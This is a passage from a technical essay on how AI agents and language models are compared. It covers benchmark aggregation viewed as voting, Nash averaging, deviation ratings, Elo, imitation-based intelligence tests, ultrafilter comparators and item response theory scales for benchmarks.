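$\Sigma$ is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank over all tasks and the average total. In the cycle, A, B and C have the same total, so $\Sigma$ is 0 and the three boxes have a diversity of 1. Three copies of box 1 have a diversity of 0.

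For the benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This moves every model's expected score on the task towards chance by the same proportion, so the models' expected order on that task stays the same, but the task affects the average less. A search program then looked for the combination of noise levels that changed the overall ranking most, sometimes leaving 1% or less of a task's correct answers in place.

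On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had six tasks and a diversity of 0.82, the noise reversed the order of 54% of pairs of models and moved one model by 86% of the length of the table. On SuperGLUE, which had eight language tasks that resemble each other more and a diversity of 0.13, the noise reversed 12% of pairs and moved no model by more than 33% of the length of the table. Across these benchmarks, diversity and the share of reversed pairs had a correlation of 0.96.

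For the benchmarks that count wins, Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models and added whichever of the others changed their order most. The correlation was weaker, at 0.61, perhaps because they had to fill in missing scores. On more than half of these benchmarks, at least one top model moved at least half the length of the table.

Part of the first result follows from arithmetic. Noise on a task has much the same effect as giving the task less weight, and the weights hardly matter if all the tasks rank the models alike. So a tester can safely ignore the weights only if her tests all give nearly the same ranking, in which case one test would have been enough.

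### Stuffing the ballot box

The experimenter can also choose the winner by adding copies of a box, without changing any result. If she adds two more copies of box 1 to the three boxes in the cycle, A beats B by 4 to 1 and C by 3 to 2, so A wins. Adding two copies of box 2 instead would make B the winner, and adding two of box 3 would make C the winner.

Averages have the same weakness. In Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, the example is a benchmark with three tasks:

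| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 |

Now suppose we add a slight variant of task 3, on which the agents score 77, 84 and 98. The averages become 84, 85 and 88, and the ranking reverses.

Forbidding duplicates would require someone to recognise them. Two boxes can test the same skill even if their programs are completely different. Identical records don't prove that boxes are duplicates either, since the box that never gives a reward and the random password box can produce the same record. Legg and Veness didn't have this problem, because in their test the number of times an environment came up was its weight. If a stranger supplies the boxes and each box counts equally, the stranger has chosen how much weight each skill gets.

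A model's developer can also influence the vote by training on some of the tests. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, treat this as bribing voters. They prove that choosing the right datasets to train on is NP-hard if the benchmark ranks by win rate, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Because this result describes only the worst case, they also derive the smallest number of datasets a developer would need to train on to reach the top of a given leaderboard, for several ways of combining results.

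### Letting an opponent choose the tests

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a way to make copies harmless, which they call Nash averaging. Imagine two people playing a game with the table of scores. One picks an agent and wants a high score. The other picks a task at the same time and wants a low one. Both may choose at random, with any probabilities they like. If $S_{ij}$ is agent $i$'s score on task $j$, they are playing for

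$$\max_{p}\,\min_{q}\,\sum_{i,j} p_i\,S_{ij}\,q_j,$$

where $p$ contains the probabilities of the agents and $q$ those of the tasks. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own probabilities. If there are several equilibria, Balduzzi and colleagues take the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly. The probabilities $q_j$ then serve as weights for the tasks, and an agent's Nash average is $\sum_j S_{ij}\,q_j$.

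In the three-task example, the second player picks task 1 about 70% of the time, task 3 about 30% and task 2 never. A and C both average 85.06 and B averages 85. Adding an exact copy of task 3 splits the 30% between the two copies and leaves the averages the same. Adding the slight variant doesn't change them either, because the second player never picks it. But the proof covers only exact copies, and Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a small change in the scores can cause a large change in the weights.

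The method also needs scores on a common scale. If we divide all the scores on task 2 by 10, the second player will always pick task 2, and A wins. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore rescale the scores on each task to run from 0 to 1, but then the scale depends on which agents took part. A task on which every agent scores 0 cannot be rescaled, and if it stays in the table unchanged, the second player always picks it and every agent ties at 0.

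Balduzzi and colleagues tried the method on 20 agents and 54 Atari games. The agents included several learning programs, a program that pressed buttons at random, and a human. The human tied for first place with the best programs. They took this as a sign that the programs' apparent superiority came from a choice of games that suited them. That may be true, but the method usually produces a tie at the top, because every agent that the first player picks with nonzero probability must have the same average. Otherwise, the player would drop the weaker ones.

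*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) lists two other drawbacks. The weights may fall on just a few tasks even when results from many are available, and a tester who considers one task more important can't express this by adding copies of it. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes control away from the user.

They also stress that it needs a diverse set of agents. It treats two tasks as copies if all the agents tested so far score the same on both. The combination lock, for instance, will probably look like a copy of the box that never pays until someone enters an agent that learns from its failed attempts. The method thus needs no description of the environments, but which of them are alike depends on who has tried them. (Statistical models that estimate difficulty from results depend on the agents too, in a different way.)

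A more recent method, in *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tries to fix the problem caused by impossible tasks with a three-player game. Two players each pick a model and try to outscore each other. The third picks a task and earns the size of the gap between their scores, so a task that every model fails earns nothing.

A referee draws two models and a task, using probabilities that all three players know, and recommends one to each player. The probabilities form an equilibrium if no player would gain on average by ignoring the referee and always making the same choice. A model's rating is the average change in payoff for a player who always picks that model instead of following the referee, so it is never above zero. There may be many equilibria, so the method chooses one that makes the highest rating as low as possible, then the second-highest, and so on. Marris and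 colleagues prove that the resulting ratings are unique and that adding copies of models or tasks doesn't change them.

Marris and colleagues used August 2024 results from LiveBench, which tests language models on 18 tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first place, and each was particularly good at something different. They think it is risky to rank models like these above one another without further assumptions.

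The ratings still depend on units, since multiplying a task's scores by ten also multiplies the gaps available to the third player by ten. If the same game used only wins and losses, neither units nor copies would matter. But a win by one point would again count as much as a win by 31, and the constant guesser and the counter would still tie.

### Agents as each other's tests

In chess or Go, agents can test each other directly, and nobody has to choose a set of boxes. Chess players use Elo ratings, which predict that player $i$ will beat player $j$ with probability

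$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}},$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are their ratings. A lead of 200 points means a 76% chance of winning. After each game, the winner gains points in proportion to how surprising the win was, and the loser loses the same number.

Elo assumes that a player who beats the stronger of two opponents will usually beat the weaker one. Rock, paper and scissors all get the same rating, so Elo predicts a 50% chance for paper against rock. Balduzzi and colleagues found a milder cycle among Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat another 70% of the time, the second always beat the program Zen, and Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Elo predicted the wrong likely winner in two of the three pairings.

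Copies matter here as well, because every opponent is in effect an environment. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. All three have a rating of 0. If a second copy of C joins, A's rating drops to −63 and B's rises to +63, though neither plays any differently.

Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, proposes a contest without scores, based on the Turing test. To compare agents A and B, an experimenter tells one instance of B that it will talk to either another B or an A, with equal probability. If it is an A, the experimenter has told it to pretend to be a B. The first B then guesses which one it talked to. A counts as at least as intelligent as B, written $A \geq_\epsilon B$, if B guesses correctly with probability at most $\tfrac12 + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. A is strictly more intelligent if $A \geq_\epsilon B$ holds but $B \geq_\epsilon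 A$ does not. The idea is that an agent that can pass for B can do everything B can do, as far as B can tell.

This gives a ranking only if A ≥ B and B ≥ C together imply A ≥ C. Mitropolsky argues that they do for a restricted class of agents, in a version of the test where the guesser may consult a fresh copy of itself. When an agent in this class is the guesser, it must sometimes ask its partner to imitate any given member of the class. When asked for an imitation, it must give an answer that does not depend on the earlier conversation.

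In the argument, B sometimes asks its partner to imitate C. If the partner is A pretending to be B, B gets A's imitation of C. B can't distinguish this from a real B's imitation of C, because A ≥ B. C can't distinguish them either, or else B could ask a copy of itself to play C and use the copy's reaction as a detector. Since B ≥ C, B's imitation passes for C, so A's does too.

Mitropolsky admits that his argument shows what an agent could do to find out, while the definition depends on what it actually does. He also admits that he doesn't work out the right value of $\epsilon$, and this gap is larger than he suggests. He requires each request for an imitation to have a probability of at least $\epsilon$. If B asks for C with exactly that probability, always guesses correctly when it does and otherwise guesses at random, its success rate is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}$. This is within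 the tolerance, so A ≥ B can hold even though B detects A's imitation every time it asks for one. To prevent this, the minimum probability of asking would have to be well above the tolerance.

An agent with a secret causes a more basic problem. Giving any agent A a random 20-press password, like the one on the password box, produces a new agent, A+. It behaves just like A, except that it asks its partner for the password when it is the guesser and gives the password when another agent asks. A+ can imitate A perfectly by keeping quiet about the password. A can imitate A+ only by guessing the password, with about one chance in a million, so A+ guesses wrong only about once in two million conversations. By the definition, A+ is strictly more intelligent than A, because it knows 20 bits that nobody could have worked out.

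If a second copy of A has a different password, neither agent can pass for the other, so neither is at least as intelligent as the other. Yet Mitropolsky writes that any two agents are comparable. His restricted class doesn't exclude these agents, because they can ask for the password in half of their conversations and for an imitation in the rest, and still guess correctly about three quarters of the time. By contrast, an agent that always guesses "another B" is right exactly half the time, so every agent, even one that always presses left, counts as at least as intelligent as that agent.

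Mitropolsky mentions a variant in which the imitator can first question a separate copy of the guesser. This defeats A+, which tells its password to anyone who asks. But an agent with a much longer password could keep it secret and use it to compute a reply to a random number, as the chip in a bank card does. Even if the imitator collected thousands of old replies beforehand, the guesser would still ask about a new number.

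## Does an infinite set of environments make the vote work?

Arrow's theorem applies only when the number of voters is finite. In 1970 Peter Fishburn proved that with infinitely many voters, some voting rules meet all of Arrow's conditions without a dictator. Alexander based his method of comparing agents on Fishburn's result, with environments as the voters, because there is no limit to the number of possible environments.

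Suppose the experimenter's crate holds infinitely many boxes, numbered 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each box counts as a vote for the agent that earns more in it.

### What counts as a majority?

She can no longer just count the votes. If A wins in the even-numbered boxes and B in the odd-numbered ones, both win infinitely many. She could look at A's share of the first thousand boxes, the first million and so on, but that share may never converge. Even if it does, the votes can still form a cycle. If the three boxes from Condorcet's cycle repeat forever, A beats B in two thirds of the boxes, B beats C in two thirds, and C beats A in two thirds.

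Instead of counting, we can specify which sets of boxes are enough to win a vote. Mathematicians call a collection of such winning blocs an ultrafilter if it meets four conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Properness | The empty set is not a winning bloc. |
| Upward closure | Adding boxes to a winning bloc produces another winning bloc. |
| Intersection | The boxes that two winning blocs have in common form a winning bloc. |
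| Maximality | For any set of boxes, either that set or the set of all other boxes is a winning bloc. |

Alexander suggests two ways to think about these conditions. In an election, maximality is obvious because one of two candidates has to win, but the intersection condition looks wrong. In the three-box cycle, boxes 1 and 3 elect A over B, and boxes 1 and 2 elect B over C, so the condition would make box 1 a winning bloc by itself. We can also take "winning bloc" to mean "almost every box". The intersection condition is then natural, because if almost every box is red and almost every box is heavy, almost every box is both. But maximality looks absurd, since it implies that almost every whole number is even or almost every whole number is odd.

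*Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2021) explains that the intersection condition prevents cycles. If one winning bloc ranks A above B and another ranks B above C, only the boxes in both blocs are certain to rank A above C, so those boxes must be enough to win.

With finitely many boxes, the four conditions always produce a dictator. Suppose the smallest winning bloc contains at least two boxes, and pick one of them. By maximality, either that box alone is a winning bloc or all the other boxes together are. In the second case, the original bloc still wins without that box. Either way, some winning bloc is smaller than the smallest one, which is impossible. So the smallest winning bloc is a single box, and that box decides every vote.

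With infinitely many boxes, there may be no smallest winning bloc. An ultrafilter is called free if no single box is a winning bloc. Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist, but nobody can exhibit one. Eastaugh (2023), in *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics*, points out that proving they exist requires adding something like the axiom of choice to the standard axioms of set theory. The axiom of choice asserts that certain sets exist without describing how to construct them.

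*Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators* (Kirman and Sondermann, 1972) shows how ultrafilters arise in voting. Consider a rule that combines voters' rankings of three or more candidates into one ranking. A set of voters is decisive if the combined ranking puts $x$ above $y$ whenever everyone in the set prefers $x$ to $y$. If the rule works for all possible rankings and satisfies unanimity and independence, the decisive sets form an ultrafilter, and the rule has a dictator exactly when the ultrafilter is not free. Arrow's theorem follows because no ultrafilter on a finite set is free.

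Alexander applies this theorem to an election in which the candidates are the three possible verdicts on two agents: a win for A, a win for B, or a tie. A single election of this kind doesn't need an ultrafilter, because a majority vote among any odd number of environments would settle it. This follows from Black's theorem, since his scheme allows an environment only three rankings of the verdicts, and these fit on a line with the tie in the middle. Majority voting can fail only when the verdicts on A and B, B and C, and A and C have to be consistent with each other.

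### The comparator

Alexander calls an infinite list of environments $e_0, e_1, e_2, \dots$ together with an ultrafilter $\mathcal{U}$ an electorate. For an electorate $E$, he defines

$$A >_E B \quad\text{if}\quad \{\,n : A \text{ outperforms } B \text{ on } e_n\,\} \in \mathcal{U}.$$

A is more intelligent than B if the environments in which A earns more form a winning bloc. The two are equally intelligent, written $A =_E B$, if the environments in which they tie form a winning bloc.

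Exactly one of three verdicts always holds: A is more intelligent, B is, or they are equal. The environments divide into A's wins, B's wins and ties. At most one of these sets is a winning bloc, because no two of them overlap and the empty set is never a winning bloc. If neither A's wins nor B's wins form a winning bloc, then by maximality the environments that A doesn't win form one, and so do those that B doesn't win. The ties are the intersection of these two blocs, so they form a winning bloc too.

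Cycles are impossible too. If the environments where A beats B form a winning bloc, and those where B beats C form another, then the environments in both blocs also form a winning bloc. A beats C in all of these, and perhaps in others, so by upward closure the environments where A beats C form a winning bloc.

In the endless version of Condorcet's cycle, the same reasoning shows that exactly one of the three types of box is a winning bloc. If it is the second type, the overall ranking of the agents is B, C, A, as in box 2, even though A beats B in two thirds of all the boxes. If we sort the crate into a million types instead of three, one type still decides the ranking, even against all the others together. Kirman and Sondermann called this an invisible dictator. No single box decides the ranking, but ever smaller blocs of boxes do, as if they were closing in on a box that isn't in the crate.

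The comparator covers all possible agents, so adding an agent can't change the order of two others, although it can when agents are ranked by win rate. The proofs also need very little information about the environments. They don't use rewards, observations or actions. They assume only that in each environment one agent does better or the two tie, and that if A does better than B and B does better than C, then A does better than C. This is why Alexander could say that his definition doesn't depend on what an environment is. Alexander and Pedersen restate it for any set of agents, any set of environments and any function that gives each pair a score, so it also covers agents and environments that involve chance, such as the coin games.

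The comparator can be turned into a numerical score. An agent's scores on the whole list form an infinite sequence of real numbers, and mathematicians use a free ultrafilter to treat such sequences as numbers called hyperreals. *A game-theoretic derivation of the $\sqrt{dt}$ effect* (2018) explains that any hyperreal is less than, equal to or greater than any other. $A >_E B$ means that A's sequence is the larger hyperreal. An agent that scores 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on beats one that always scores 0, but loses to one that scores a millionth of a point in every environment.

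### Teams and quitters

Alexander wanted a definition simple enough to prove theorems about. In particular, he wanted to infer something about a modified agent from what he knew about the original.

Alexander's first theorem concerns a team of two agents, $A \oplus B$, which waits for the first observation, a whole number. If the number is even, the team acts as $A$ from then on, and if it is odd, the team acts as $B$. Alexander proves that if $A$ is more intelligent than $A'$ and $B$ is more intelligent than $B'$, then $A \oplus B$ is more intelligent than $A' \oplus B'$. This holds because either the environments with an even first observation or those with an odd one form a winning bloc. If the even ones do, the vote between the teams has the same result as the vote between $A$ and $A'$.

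This sounds obvious, but it can fail if we use averages. Here is an example with two environments that count equally:

| Agent | Even environment | Odd environment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| A′ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| B′ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Team of A and B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Team of A′ and B′ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

A and B are much better than A′ and B′ on average, but each acts only where it is weak, so their team loses. Alexander leaves open whether this can happen on the Legg-Hutter measure, but it can for at least some reference machines. A machine like Hibbard's is enough if it gives these two environments equal weight and all the others together almost none.

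A second theorem covers a more general kind of team. The team does whatever A and B would both do until they first disagree. It then picks one of them by a fixed rule, based on what it has observed so far, and follows that member from then on. Alexander proves that such a team is always exactly as intelligent as A or exactly as intelligent as B. The team acts like A in some environments and like B in the rest, and one of these two groups must be a winning bloc. He compares the team to a candidate who wins because he looks like Lincoln to Lincoln's voters, however he looks to Douglas's supporters.

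I find this result hard to accept for a measure of general intelligence. Suppose A plays perfectly in every environment with an even first observation and earns nothing in the rest, while B does the reverse. Their team plays perfectly everywhere, so it does better than each of them in infinitely many environments, yet it ties with one of them. On the Legg-Hutter measure the team would beat both, provided both kinds of environment have some weight. Alexander replies that the two approaches are closer than they look, because someone could contrive a reference machine that gives B's environments so little weight that the team scores about the same as A. He also concedes that his comparators are "a rather monolithic approximation" of real intelligence.

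The other theorems are about agents that quit. An agent quits at $r$ points if it skips every turn once it has earned at least $r$, and skipping a turn is assumed to earn nothing. If rewards are never negative, quitting can't make an agent more intelligent, because the agent that plays on earns at least as much in every environment. Alexander also shows when quitting is safe if no single reward is larger than 1. Suppose A is more intelligent than B, and B would be equally intelligent if it quit at $r$ points. Then A can quit at $r+1$ points and still be more intelligent than B, because B earns less than $r+1$ in a winning bloc of environments.

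Negative rewards change this. In Legg and Hutter's game with the twenty $10 notes, a player who leaves after twelve rounds keeps $120 and doesn't get shot. Alexander concludes that whether the quitter or the persistent player is more intelligent should depend on how much risk we want an agent to take. In his theory, the choice of electorate must reflect that preference.

### A billion tests that don't count

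A free ultrafilter contains no finite set. Suppose some finite set of boxes were a winning bloc. No single box is a winning bloc, so for each box in the set, the rest of the crate is one. By the intersection condition, we can then remove the boxes from the set one at a time and still have a winning bloc after each removal. Removing the last box would make the empty set a winning bloc, which is impossible.

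So if A wins in the first billion boxes and B wins in every later one, B counts as more intelligent. Reversing the result of every test ever run wouldn't change the verdict. Choosing boxes at random doesn't help, because however the experimenter assigns probabilities to an endless list of boxes, some finite set of them will account for 99.9% of her draws, and the verdict doesn't depend on that set. Her tests could still be evidence if she assumed that the boxes she hasn't opened resemble the ones she has, but she would then be making an assumption about the environments.

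Like Hibbard, Alexander objects that simple environments, such as those with a complexity of at most 100 bits, almost completely determine an agent's Legg-Hutter score. In his comparator, these environments have no influence at all if no environment appears on the list twice, because there are fewer than $2^{101}$ programs of at most 100 bits.

But his definition allows repeats, which can bring back the dictator. If the same box appears at every even position on the list, and the even positions form a winning bloc, that box determines every verdict even though the ultrafilter is free. Banning repeats isn't enough, because infinitely many boxes could differ only in a serial number that appears in the window after the last reward.

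Alexander acknowledges that his comparators are purely theoretical and that nobody can use them for concrete calculations. He defends the infinite list by pointing out that computer scientists work with Turing machines, idealized computers that have infinite memory and can run forever. I don't think the comparison helps him much. A Turing machine that stops has used only a finite amount of memory, so a large enough real computer would give the same answer. But a long enough finite list of environments doesn't give the same result as the infinite list, or even approximate it.

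### An electorate for every opinion

Suppose A wins in infinitely many boxes and B wins in infinitely many others. Then A is more intelligent under one free ultrafilter, and B is more intelligent under another. The first can be built from any free ultrafilter on the boxes that A wins. A set of boxes from the whole crate counts as a winning bloc if the boxes in it that A wins form a winning bloc in that smaller ultrafilter. The resulting winning blocs meet all four conditions, and the set of boxes that A wins is one of them. The second ultrafilter is built the same way from the boxes that B wins.

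All free ultrafilters therefore agree that A is more intelligent only if A wins in all but finitely many environments. Suppose the crate contains coin games with infinitely many biases. If the chance of heads is between one third and two thirds, the player who always guesses 1 does slightly better than the one who counts heads. If it is above 70%, the counter does better over 100 rounds. As long as there are infinitely many boxes of both kinds, either player can be ranked as more intelligent, depending on the ultrafilter.

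If the list includes every computable environment, nearly every ranking depends on which free ultrafilter is chosen. Leike and Hutter showed that if two agents that don't act at random would at some point respond differently, one environment favours the first agent and another favours the second. Adding different serial numbers to these environments gives infinitely many versions of each, so some free ultrafilters rank the first agent higher and others rank the second higher.

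The choice of ultrafilter can even rank an absurd agent highest. Suppose box $k$ pays one point for each press that matches an endless random sequence of lefts and rights, up to $k$ points, and nothing after the first mistake. An agent that ignores everything it sees and plays the sequence from memory earns $k$ points in box $k$. A cleverer agent that would make its first mistake at press 8 earns 7 points in every box from number 8 onwards, so it loses in all but the first seven boxes. Under any free ultrafilter in which the boxes form a winning bloc, the agent that plays from memory counts as more intelligent than every agent that would ever press a wrong button in them.

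This resembles the problem of choosing a reference machine, but there are far more options. Every reference machine has a finite description, so one could in principle list them all. *Differentiating Infinite Voting Populations using Ultrafilters* (Menon, 2016) cites a theorem that there are $2^{(2^{\aleph_0})}$ free ultrafilters on the whole numbers, far more than there are real numbers. Most of them can't have a finite description, so an experimenter who had somehow picked one generally couldn't tell a colleague which it was.

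Restricting which sets of voters count as blocs makes the problem less severe. Mihara's *Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators* gives a concrete example of a rule for infinitely many voters that meets Arrow's conditions. Computing the rule's verdicts requires an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can. Some such device seems unavoidable. Eastaugh reports an earlier result of Mihara's, in which a set of voters counts as a bloc only if a computer can determine who belongs to it. Even with this restriction, computing any rule without a dictator is at least as hard as determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

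### Where did the modelling go?

The comparator uses no description of any environment, but somebody has to choose the list and the ultrafilter. Alexander's example of an electorate for one special skill consists of chess programs $P_0, P_1, P_2, \dots$, with the agent playing White against $P_i$ at position $2i$ on the list and Black at position $2i+1$. By maximality, either the even positions or the odd ones form a winning bloc. So this electorate compares chess players on their games with one colour and ignores the other, and the definition doesn't specify which. One could fix this by putting a game with each colour into every box, but only by knowing that the boxes contain chess and that chess has two colours.

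Alexander treats the ultrafilter as a single parameter that stands in for many arbitrary decisions, such as how much risk an agent should take and how much late rewards should count. He compares this to a physicist who might replace a product of several constants with one new constant. To set how much late rewards count, he suggests an ultrafilter that favours environments whose rewards shrink exponentially. He thinks that if a concept unavoidably depends on arbitrary choices, its definition should leave them open.

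That is more candid than building one choice into the definition and calling the result universal. But no experiment could tell us which ultrafilter is right, whereas physicists can measure a constant and then everyone can use the same value. An ultrafilter also gives no individual environment any importance, while a weight at least shows how important its author considers an environment.

He also argues that different electorates might measure different kinds of intelligence. People often disagree about which of two minds is more intelligent, so he considers it an advantage that A can beat B under one electorate and lose under another. This makes sense for an electorate of chess programs, because we know what they have in common, but less sense for two ultrafilters on the same list of environments if all we know is that they produce different rankings. To say which kind of intelligence each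 ultrafilter measures, we would have to describe the environments in its winning blocs.

His last defence is that he can prove things. He doubted that anyone would prove interesting structural theorems about the Legg-Hutter measure, because they would either depend on its arbitrary details or be so general that they were weak. Four years later he helped to prove some in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023). The paper studies measures that add up an agent's expected rewards with fixed weights, as Legg and Hutter's does, and don't use ultrafilters. It considers a team that picks one member by lottery before it starts and acts as that member throughout. The team's score in every environment is the average of its members' scores, weighted by their chances in the lottery, and so is its intelligence on any measure of this kind. For example,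 a team that tosses a fair coin between members scoring 0.65 and 0.30 scores 0.475. The theorem is general, but I wouldn't call it weak, because it guarantees that combining agents this way never gives an unexpected score.

The lottery team also ranks more sensibly under Alexander's original comparator, in the version that allows chance. If A does better than B in every environment of a winning bloc, the team's expected score lies strictly between A's and B's in each of those environments, so the team ranks below A and above B. The teams in his 2019 theorem, in contrast, always tie with one of their members.

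Alexander and Pedersen ask whether rankings stay the same when the rules of interaction between agent and environment change. Their work seems to be the only direct extension of the comparator so far. Suppose one laboratory allows any whole number as a reward and another allows only even numbers. We can convert the first laboratory's agents by halving every reward before they see it, and convert the second laboratory's environments in the other direction. Alexander and Pedersen call the conversion a transformation if it never changes whether one agent beats another. They prove that a transformation preserves the whole ranking, provided we convert the ultrafilter along with the environments.

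They then look for transformations between four versions of reinforcement learning, which differ in whether agents can act at random and whether environments can. Of the twelve ways to go from one version to another, only five have a transformation, and none of the five can be reversed by another transformation. The obstacle is that mixing two random agents in different proportions produces infinitely many scores between two others, whereas only finitely many are possible if all rewards are whole numbers and nothing happens at random. Alexander and Pedersen don't know whether the result still holds when rewards can be fractions. Although a transformation guarantees that the ranking is preserved, its absence doesn't prove that the ranking changes.

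Another result in the 2023 paper bears on the choice between averages and votes. Alexander and colleagues prove that a weighted measure is equivalent to performance in a single environment if the weights add up to 1 and an agent's expected total stays between −1 and 1 at every stage. At the start of each run, this single environment secretly selects one of the original environments, with a probability equal to its weight, and the agent plays in that one. Alexander had rejected single environments in 2019 because an agent could tie with the best performer by replaying a recording of its moves. But that argument requires an environment without chance. When the environment is selected at random, a recording from one run may be useless in the next.

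## Can difficulty be estimated from results alone?

The experimenter with the crate of sealed boxes has a long record of which agents succeeded in which boxes. She has so far needed something from outside the record, such as a set of weights or an ultrafilter, to turn it into a ranking. Perhaps she can at least work out from the record how hard each box is. Psychologists do this routinely with exam questions. If most people get a question wrong, it is probably hard, and somebody who gets it right probably knows the subject well. Each judgement depends on the other, so psychologists make both at once, using item response theory (an item is a single question or task). Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes it as a family of mathematical models that connect observed answers with a trait nobody can observe directly. The models place each person on a continuous scale for that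 trait.

### Ability minus difficulty

A common version uses one number for each agent and two for each task. The chance that the agent succeeds is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}},$$

where $\theta$ is the agent's ability, $b$ is the task's difficulty and $a$ is the task's slope, which determines how quickly the chance rises with ability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half.

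Suppose an agent has an ability of 0, all slopes are 1, and the agent opens box X in 80% of its attempts. Then $1/(1+e^{b}) = 0.8$, so $e^b = 0.25$ and X's difficulty, $b$, is about −1.39. If the agent opens box Y in 20% of its attempts, the same calculation gives Y a difficulty of about +1.39. The experimenter can place both boxes on a difficulty scale without knowing what is in them.

She can also test the scale. Suppose a second agent opens X 90% of the time. Its odds are 9 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 for the first agent, which gives it an ability of 0.81. The formula predicts that it will open Y 36% of the time. If it opens Y only 5% of the time, the formula or the assumption of equal slopes is wrong. With many agents and boxes, no set of numbers will match every result exactly, so a computer searches for the set that comes closest.

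This is the Elo formula with a task in place of the opponent, except that Elo ratings have a fixed slope of about 0.006. For multiple-choice questions, psychologists often add a third number for each task, the chance $c$ of guessing right, as Hernández-Orallo explains in his 2013 paper:

$$P = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

With four options, $c$ is 0.25, and an agent whose ability equals the difficulty has a 62.5% chance instead of 50%.

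If all the agents attempt the same tasks, difficulty matters less than one might expect. Suppose every slope is 1, there is no guessing, and each task ends in success or failure. The best-fitting ability is then the one at which the expected number of successes equals the actual number. An agent that solves three hard tasks and fails three easy ones gets the same ability as one that does the reverse, so counting successes is enough to rank the agents. If the slopes differ, successes on steep tasks count for more, but difficulty matters mainly when agents have attempted different tasks.

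### Two laboratories with nothing in common

If we add 5 to every ability and every difficulty in the example, the first agent has an ability of 5, and the boxes have difficulties of 3.61 and 6.39. The differences between ability and difficulty stay the same, so the predicted success rates do too. The predictions also stay the same if we double every ability and difficulty and halve every slope. The results therefore can't determine where zero is or how large a unit is, and we have to fix both by convention.

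That is harmless as long as everything is on one scale. But suppose one laboratory runs agents A and B in its own crate, and another runs C and D in a different crate. We can add 5 to the abilities of C and D and to the difficulties of their boxes, leave the first laboratory's numbers alone, and again no predicted success rate changes. If A opens 80% of its boxes and C opens 20% of its own, A may be much better than C, or C may be much better and have had much harder boxes. More attempts in the same crates won't show which is true.

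The laboratories need to have an agent or a box in common. If all the slopes are known to be 1, a single agent that has tried both crates is enough, because it must have the same ability on both scales. If the laboratories also have to estimate the slopes, one shared agent does not determine the size of the second laboratory's unit. Two shared agents of different ability would determine it, as would one shared box with the same difficulty and slope for every agent.

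### What the agents have to be like

The formula describes each agent by a single number, its ability. Suppose one box opens after twenty lefts and another after twenty rights, and that 80% of agents always press left and 20% always press right. Each agent opens exactly one box, so with equal slopes they all get the same ability, which we can set to 0. The boxes get difficulties of −1.39 and +1.39, as before. The formula then gives every agent an 80% chance of opening the first box, when in fact each agent either always opens it or never does.

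If a second experimenter's crowd is mostly agents that press right, she will find that the first box is the hard one. If one dimension of ability were enough, the choice of crowd wouldn't matter much. Otherwise the crowd has to represent the agents she wants to know about. This is usually manageable for exams. Hernández-Orallo notes that psychologists generally calculate an item's difficulty from earlier tests on the same population, not from a theory of what makes the task hard. It is less clear what a representative population of machines would be.

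The method also assumes that once we know an agent's ability, its result on one task doesn't help us predict its result on another. Ten copies of a box violate this assumption, yet the calculation counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence. The combination lock also violates it, because an agent that learns from its failures is more likely to succeed on the next attempt.

When nobody has opened a box, a higher difficulty always fits the failures slightly better, so the best estimate is infinity. After a thousand failures, the box with a random 20-press password and the box that never pays anyone both get this estimate. In practice the software returns a finite number, but only because its developers have built in assumptions about which difficulties are plausible.

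### A scale for language models

AI researchers often face the problem of the two laboratories. New models get nearly everything right on many old benchmarks, and old models get nearly everything wrong on many new ones, so testers stop running those combinations. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) linked the benchmarks through models that had taken several of them. They treated each benchmark as a single task and a model's percentage score on it as the model's chance of success. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. To ensure enough overlap, they included only models with results on at least four benchmarks.

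They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. This left 253 numbers to estimate. They minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. The calculation usually took a few seconds. GPT-4 had an estimated ability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the June 2024 version) 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. The calculation did not use the models' dates, yet the best models' ability rose fairly steadily, by about 0.55 a year.

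Ho and colleagues then tested whether the result was robust. They repeated the calculation 100 times, leaving out randomly chosen benchmarks, and the median annual gain was 0.54. Using another benchmark to fix the scale changed little. They also compared benchmarks that AI companies had publicly reported with benchmarks that none of them had, on the theory that companies train for the tests they report. Models came out 0.12 higher on the reported ones, about a fifth of a year's progress, but splitting the benchmarks at random often produced differences as large.

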